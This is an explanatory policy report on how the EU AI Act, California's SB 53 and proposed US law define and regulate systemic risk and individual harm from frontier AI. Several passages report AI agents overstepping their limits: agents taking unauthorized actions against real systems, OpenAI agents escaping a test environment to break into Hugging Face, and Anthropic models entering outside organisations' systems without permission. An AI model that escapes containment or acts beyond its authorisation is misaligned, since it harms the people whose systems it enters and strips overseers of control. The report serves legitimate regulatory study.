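# How governments regulate systemic risk and individual harm from frontier AI models

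## What systemic risk and individual harm mean in law on frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many unrelated jobs, from drafting a contract to writing software, and that other companies can build it into their products. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's numerical parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and legislators use it as a rough sign of capability. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities"; California's frontier law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. EU legislators expected to adjust their threshold, and the European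 Commission's *Recital 111* provides for doing so as algorithms and hardware improve.

Governments regulate frontier AI models because they fear two kinds of harm. Individual harm is injury, loss or a violation of rights suffered by an identifiable person, who can in principle complain or sue. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of harm that spreads through a society, a market or shared infrastructure, though there is considerable disagreement about its exact meaning.

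### One model, two cases

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells access to it. When a user asks about a neighbour, the model falsely answers that he went to prison for killing a child. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) discusses a similar real case, in which ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man to a child murder.

The harm falls on one known person. If he learns of the answer, he can complain to a regulator or sue for defamation, though he may struggle to prove that anyone believed it. The developer could have trained the model beforehand to decline questions about private people or to check such claims against a source, but testing probably would not have found this particular sentence about him. A remedy afterwards still helps him, because the company can block the answer and pay for the damage.

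Now a criminal group uses the same model to find a flaw in the records software that most of a country's hospitals run, and to write the code that exploits it. Hospitals lose their records for nine days, and neighboring emergency departments close at the same time. Some patients die, thousands wait longer for surgery, and people who were never ill can no longer count on a hospital to take them. The family of a patient who died could try to sue the developer, but they would probably have to show that delayed treatment caused the death, that the attack caused the delay, and that the model's help made a real difference to the attack. The attackers may be abroad and hard to sue. Most of the other people harmed have no claim large enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

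Before the attack, the developer could have reduced the risk by testing how much the model helps with attacks, restricting that help, and watching for accounts seeking it. The software firm could have fixed the flaw. None of the patients could have made either of them take these steps.

The hospital attack is invented, but its elements are plausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyber operations. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

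Of the four definitions below, one puts the hospital attack in a category other than systemic risk, and another covers it only if the attackers used the model in a certain way. Most readers would call the attack a systemic risk and the false accusation an individual harm.

### Systemic risk in finance

The term "systemic risk" came to AI law from banking. Hacker and colleagues trace its use in policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, in which a committee of central banks examined how banks net out the payments they owe one another. After the crash of 2008, the EU defined the term in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The economists Kaufman and Scott gave one of the most cited definitions, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to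 breakdowns in individual parts or components".

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose *n* banks each face a loss with variance σ², and every pair of losses has correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the losses are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average loss across a hundred banks has one hundredth of the variance of a single bank's loss, and the system absorbs any one failure. If ρ is 0.3, the figure is about 31 hundredths, and adding more banks cannot bring it below 30 hundredths because the shared exposure remains.

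*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar floor for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. In their model, a firm that runs one agent can estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and the number of things it affects. When many firms run agents on the same foundation model, a fault in that model affects all the agents at once, and adding more agents does not dilute the effect. The paper's numbers are illustrative and nobody has yet fitted its model to data, so it establishes a mechanism but does not estimate its size.

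The hospital attack is systemic under the financial test because the hospitals share software. If only one hospital had failed, its neighbours would have taken its patients. The result does not depend on how advanced the attackers' model was. However, the test excludes some very grave harms. A poisoning that killed two hundred people in one town, for example, might not disrupt any larger system.

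### Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act gives its own definition of systemic risk in point 65 of *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission. A risk must meet every condition in the definition to count as systemic.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific". The strictest requires the whole category of risk to be new with the most advanced models, which would exclude nearly everything, since older models can already help with hacking or propaganda. The loosest requires only that the risk come from something advanced models do, such as producing text, even if older models do it too. The middle reading requires the level of risk, which the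 Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity, to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. Hacker and colleagues think this reading prevails, though they would prefer a more open one. They base this on the Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models, and on the Act's use of compute and benchmarks to identify those capabilities.

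This reading of the text is sensible, but its result is odd. The risk to the hospitals is not systemic, no matter how many close, if an older and cheaper model would have served the attackers just as well.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The market test may be there because the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise internal market rules. Read narrowly, the test would exclude harm to dignity or to an election unless it also affected commerce. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute the market, so harm to them already affects the market, but they admit that the wording does not settle the question.

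Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer, through the companies that use the model in their products, to their customers. A dangerous ability or a defect in the model can pass into every product built on it.

The hospital attack probably meets all of this, provided the model gave the attackers much more help than older ones could. The EU's Code of Practice for these models names cyber offence among its specified systemic risks. A single false accusation does not qualify, because it lacks scale and because inventing facts is hardly specific to the best models. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 fabricated at a rate of 40% and GPT-4 at 29%. Both models are old now, but what matters here is that the more advanced one fabricated less. The researchers see only a narrow route to treating even mass fabrication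 as systemic under the Act, perhaps by arguing that advanced models are more convincing when they are wrong.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act's better-known "high-risk" category depends on how an AI system is used, for instance in hiring or policing, while systemic risk concerns what a model can do before anyone has put it to a specific use. Hacker and colleagues point out that many ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk list. The man accused of murder may therefore get no help from either category and have to seek a remedy under older law.

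### The category in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment with no legal force, but officials in many countries read it, and it gives "systemic risk" a different meaning. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how they arise, placing malicious use and malfunction in separate categories from systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy", and they examine two such risks, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

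So the hospital attack, which a financial regulator would clearly consider systemic, falls under malicious use. The false accusation would be a malfunction, or malicious use if somebody had fabricated it to ruin the man. The systemic category covers risks that require no attacker or fault, such as effects on jobs and skills. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI. Bengio and colleagues say that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive. They also left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which they had included the year before.

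### Catastrophic risk in California

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53, uses the narrower term "catastrophic risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage or loss worth "more than one billion dollars".

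Legislators chose the casualty figure. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Under the codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, harm of this size counts only if the model also does one of three things: gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

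The hospital attack fits this definition if the criminals ran the model as an agent that broke in by itself, and more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured. If they used the model as an adviser, asking for each step and running the code themselves, the attack does not fit on the plain wording, whatever the death toll, because expert assistance counts only for the listed weapons. Legislators also excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A later California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

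### What falls between the definitions

Job loss is central to the Safety Report's category of systemic risk, but California's definition excludes it because unemployment is neither an injury nor property damage and does not come from a single incident. Someone could argue that mass unemployment harms "society as a whole" under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, but they would also have to show that the most advanced models carry markedly more of that risk than ordinary ones.

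Market concentration fits the definitions less well, because none of them treats a supplier's market power as the harm itself. In the financial sense, dependence on one supplier is a cause of systemic risk, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting it. Bengio and colleagues do not include market power among their two systemic risks. The EU definition mentions "reach" and "the Union market" but covers only risks specific to a model's capabilities.

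Many small harms can add up without meeting a legal threshold. For example, a model that causes one death in each of 60 unconnected incidents does not reach California's threshold. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on a comparison of the Californian and EU incident rules by Gomez and colleagues, report that neither set of rules has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small. The EU Act's concept of a "widespread infringement" covers unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, but it is separate from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

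### Where the two kinds of harm overlap

Individual and systemic harm are easy to tell apart in the two cases because both are extreme. For cases in between, Hacker and colleagues propose four tests, which consider the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it cascades through connected systems. One false accusation fails these tests, but millions of plausible falsehoods may pass them, because courts, voters and employers come to distrust information they need, and correcting any single falsehood does not restore that trust.

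AI-generated sexual images can be both an individual harm and a systemic risk. When the chatbot Grok produced intimate images of people without their consent and users spread them on the platform X, each person depicted suffered a distinct wrong. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless treat the episode as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk from combining a model with a large platform. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% of respondents, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated such images of them.

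Systemic harm can also be individual harm, as when patients die in an attack on a hospital. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers both the death of a single person and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Governments work with a fairly small set of instruments:

- A safety framework is a developer's written account of which risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards and who decides.
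- A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold.
- An incident report is a notice to an authority that a defined harm, security failure or loss of control has occurred.
- An audit is a formal review, by insiders or an independent body, of whether a developer complies with a standard or with its own procedures.
- Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm one has caused.
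- A licence is permission that a company must obtain from a government before it trains or releases a model.

Licences and most evaluations apply before any harm occurs, as does a framework if the developer follows it. Liability applies afterwards, although the prospect of paying can make a company careful in advance. An incident report is made after a harm and may prevent another. Audits can take place before or after harm.

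Rules that act after the harm can give the man accused of murder much of what he needs, but they mostly can't do the same for the hospital patients. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible act, which holds for a death but less well for an attack that takes days to spread and that someone might notice on the first evening. Prevention is also difficult because somebody must foresee the harm. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a conceptual paper without data of its own, Paz (2025) argues that lists of risks drawn up in advance miss harms that arise from the interaction of models, firms and the rules themselves.

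In practice, most governments have tended to act late. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities generally can't enforce prohibitions on use until somebody has misused the system.

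## Binding duties under one regulator in the European Union

The European Union acts earlier than most governments. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of frontier models before anyone has misused a model, and the European Commission can fine developers who neglect them. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts them with the non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued.

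### The case for a statutory duty

One argument for a legal duty is that the people a model could harm, such as the patients in the hypothetical hospital attack, cannot make its developer test it. A statute lets a public authority require testing on their behalf. The authority can ask what tests the developer ran without waiting for a death or proving what caused it.

Legislators gave a further reason in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Many products can depend on one model, and the companies that make them need to know what the model can and can't do. Only the developer knows this well, and a small software firm has little leverage over a supplier the size of Google, so a duty on the developer helps every company that builds on the model.

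Competition strengthens the argument for binding duties. A developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company has a reason to hurry. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said competition is now so tough that companies may release products they have not tested enough. A voluntary promise is hard to keep under that pressure. A law that binds everyone who sells in the EU removes some of the disadvantage of being careful, though a developer can still lose customers to rivals in other markets.

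Defenders of the Act also want one regulator. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to the EU's data protection law, which leaves enforcement to authorities in 27 countries. Critics say some of these authorities have too few resources and apply the rules inconsistently. A frontier model is the same in every member state, and few people in Europe are qualified to test one, so there is a good case for putting those people in a single office. However, a mistake by the AI Office affects the whole Union. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect.

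### A safety law that rests on market powers

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to regulate the safety of technology. The Act's preamble, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data and mainly supports the Act's limits on biometric surveillance. The duties on model developers rest on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works.

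The argument for common EU rules is that if each member state wrote its own rules for frontier models, a developer might face 27 different sets, and a model could be lawful in one country but unlawful in another. The Court of Justice does not accept this kind of argument automatically. In 2000 it struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. But if a law does help the market, legislators may also use it to protect health and safety.

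Under this legal basis, the duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that means making it available there for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an interface that other software can call. The duties also cover companies outside the EU, and some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. It is less clear whether they apply to a model that a developer is still testing, and lawyers are now arguing over this in the first enforcement cases.

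### How a model comes to carry the extra duties

The Act calls a company that places a model on the market a "provider". Article 51 determines which providers have duties about systemic risk. The main condition, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model below that threshold can still qualify if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert. *Annex XIII* to the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the criteria for designation, including the model's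 size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will do so. Developers reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so they usually know before a run ends that the model will meet the condition.

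The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission's guidelines require it to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company has a good case if it spent 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an experimental design that turned out badly, and the model performs no better than those its rivals released three years earlier. A company with a very capable model probably doesn't have a good case even if its safeguards are excellent, because safeguards limit what users can get out of the model without reducing its underlying capabilities.

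The provider carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the provider's arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
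- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties on documentation and downstream information, unless the model has systemic risk.

Unlike the rules above, Article 55 obliges providers to make their models safer, but it covers only models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack, since a thief who copies a model may be able to remove its safeguards.

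Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Frontier developers replace their models often, so this delay matters less for the newest models than for older ones that companies still use.

### The Safety and Security chapter of the Code

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted the first one, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

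A provider that follows this chapter starts by writing its safety framework. It then applies the framework to each model, beginning with a list of risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

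The provider must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, but the Code requires a provider to examine them in detail only if it identifies them as systemic for its model. A provider therefore has more discretion to exclude a risk of mass discrimination than a risk of cyberattack.

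The next step is risk modelling, which means working out how the model could lead to harm. In the hospital attack, the criminals have to get past the model's refusals, obtain a working attack, and spread it from one hospital to the rest before anyone fixes the flaw. The developer might estimate that one attempt in ten gets past the refusals, one in five of those produces a working attack, and one in twenty of those spreads. The chance per attempt would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a thousand, so a thousand attempts a year would lead to one widespread attack a year on average. If better refusals let through only one attempt in a hundred, the average would fall to one widespread attack every ten years.

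These figures are invented, and real developers have little data for most of the steps. The Code lets a provider express its estimates in words or scores instead of numbers. Even a rough model can be useful because it shows where a safeguard would help most.

The provider compares the result with its acceptance criteria, the rules by which it decides whether a risk is low enough. It must set measurable risk tiers, usually defined by capability, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without expert help. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so that the provider has decided in advance what would change its decision. The provider must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed the model again.

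The Code normally requires outside experts to take part in the evaluation, with exceptions, for instance when a provider searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Virkkunen described this as an obligation under the AI Act in an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but Article 55 requires evaluation without saying that outsiders must do it. The difference matters for companies that have not signed the Code, because they have not committed to its requirement.

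The provider sets all of this out in a model report to the AI Office. The report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also specify the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The provider normally submits the report by the time it releases the model, and must update it if something undermines the reasoning. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

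Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside the company does this work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of that commitment, the provider must allocate four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, for example through a board committee |
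| Risk ownership | Managing a particular risk day to day |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work as it proceeds |
| Risk assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the process is adequate |

Responsibilities are divided so that a manager who wants to release a product on time is not the only person judging whether it is safe. People with these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could still assign the responsibilities on paper and ignore the auditor, which is presumably why the same commitment requires a healthy "risk culture", though that is much harder for a regulator to check.

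### Who signed, and what signing changes

Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In May 2026, Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 bind a provider whether or not it signs. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with those articles, whereas a company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Act reserves a presumption of conformity for companies that follow European harmonised standards, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Martino Lena (2026) therefore overstates the effect of signing in *How the EU AI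 Office Can See the Choices* by writing that it creates a "presumption of compliance".

Companies that sign the Code gain greater trust from the Commission. Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

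### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first tool and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

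Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure and gives companies rights such as access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings (summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

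Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

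Fines come under Article 101. For a provider with annual worldwide turnover *T*, the ceiling is

max(3% × *T*, €15 million).

The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet's limit would exceed €9 billion. For a start-up with turnover of €50 million, the limit is 30% of annual turnover. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

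Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, contains no lower ceiling and applies the 3% ceiling to those refusals as well. With a lower ceiling, a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to withhold information than to disclose it.

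The AI Office has sources other than the companies' own answers. It runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, another for businesses that build on a model, and a complaint tool for the public. The man a chatbot falsely accused of murder could use the complaint tool if one company made both the chatbot and its underlying model, because the AI Office supervises such systems. However, he would have to allege a breach of the Act, which a false answer is not necessarily, and he would not receive any of the money from a fine.

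### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. That may be when the news became public, since Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend.

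The Commission said that more than thirty companies had received requests, but did not name them. Virkkunen later said, according to TVN24, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety questions covered security, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring after release. The AI Office asked, among other security questions, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

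Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" probably means little here. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot, but treats requests to model providers under Article 91 separately. A provider that ignores an Article 91 request risks a fine.

The safety questions followed incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

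Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on the Friday before ECO's report of 9 November; Bloomberg's sources said the contact took place in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

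The Commission had not opened formal proceedings when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* appeared in December, although some news outlets called its actions an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings would also be politically difficult, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

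Four months without a fine or an order is not in itself a sign of weakness. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The requests show that the AI Office can get the leading developers to answer its questions, but not yet that it can make a developer change a model.

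### Models that escape during testing

The Commission's first major case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Constantin and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both raise this objection.

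Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

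The lawyers clearly have the better reading of the text for an ordinary test that stays inside the laboratory. An agent that has broken into someone else's servers less clearly counts as still "in testing". The Commission can also point to Article 52, which may require a provider to notify it of a model still in training, so legislators cannot have meant every duty to begin only at release. But a duty to notify the Commission is much narrower than a duty to contain an experiment. The Commission's position would be stronger if an escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, because the provider's duties for that model would have begun.

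No court has ruled on the question. If the Commission loses, a company could have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model it sells, yet have no obligation to the Office for damage caused by a more capable model that it uses only in its laboratory. Legislators would then probably have to amend the Act, and its market basis might be awkward for regulating a model that nobody has offered for sale.

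### Who decides what counts as safe

Even where the Act clearly applies, providers write their own acceptance criteria. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is therefore enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers make many judgments that look technical but depend on values, and the Code does not require them to disclose these judgments as choices.

One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so it was unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If the company's threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, the model needs them only under the first method. OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it, but another developer could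 choose differently.

Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The company relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning that it had acceptable aims to begin with. Better tests would not settle whether that was enough, because somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

The objection is right that the provider decides first, but a defender of the Act can reply that the Commission can test the model, reject the provider's reasoning and require changes, subject to review by the Court of Justice. The legal duty comes from Article 55, not from the provider's criteria. Under the Code, the provider also has to commit to measurable tiers and explain them in writing, which makes it harder to change them after a bad result. Letting developers decide first is also practical, because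 they know their models best and a numerical limit in the statute could be out of date within a year. Martino Lena herself thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

This reply depends on the Commission using its powers. By December 2026 it had not publicly overruled any provider's judgment of what risk is acceptable, so developers have little idea what it would reject. Outsiders know even less, because providers send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only when publication helps control systemic risk.

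Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and that each developer state what it chose at each point and why. The AI Office could then identify companies that are consistent outliers and challenge them. This would make it harder to present a lenient choice as a technical necessity, though it would not establish what level of safety is sufficient. Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

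The Commission has already taken a small step towards setting the standard itself. Virkkunen said that when it requested information from companies, it also sent them guidance on how outside experts should evaluate their models.

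## Required disclosure and audits in American state law and the FRONTIER Act

California requires less of developers than the European Union does. Its frontier law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can sue if it doesn't. But the law gives no state official the power to reject the framework or order a model off the market. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add regular outside checks and a federal power to stop a dangerous model.

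### The case for publishing and checking

The argument for this approach starts from how little anyone knows about measuring AI risk. A legislature that wrote a safety test into law today would have to choose a method, a pass mark and a list of dangers, and could easily get all of them wrong. Developers would then have a reason to prepare their models for that test, even if it didn't predict real harm. If each developer must choose its own method and explain it publicly, several methods are in use at once, and outsiders can see which of them catch problems.

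A legal duty to follow a published framework also makes it harder for developers to drop their promises under pressure from rivals. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework, and it must publicly explain why if it rewrites the framework.

Publishing a framework also lets anyone read it, including a hospital group choosing a supplier, an insurer, or a researcher who notices that the company tested for the wrong thing. In the EU, by contrast, providers send their full reports to the AI Office, which has only a few dozen people working on safety. But public readers can't see a company's internal records, so the approach also needs auditors who can, and employees who can report a broken promise without losing their jobs.

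Supporters also like that the rules can be narrow. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

California adopted this approach after rejecting a stricter one. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, and asked a group of experts to study the question (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The experts reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the law as reflecting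 the experts' findings.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the company protects the model against theft and responds to safety incidents, and cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons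 within 30 days.

The law lists these subjects but leaves the decisions to the company. A developer could comply by holding back any model that gives a novice useful help with making a virus, or by holding back only a model that guides the novice through every step.

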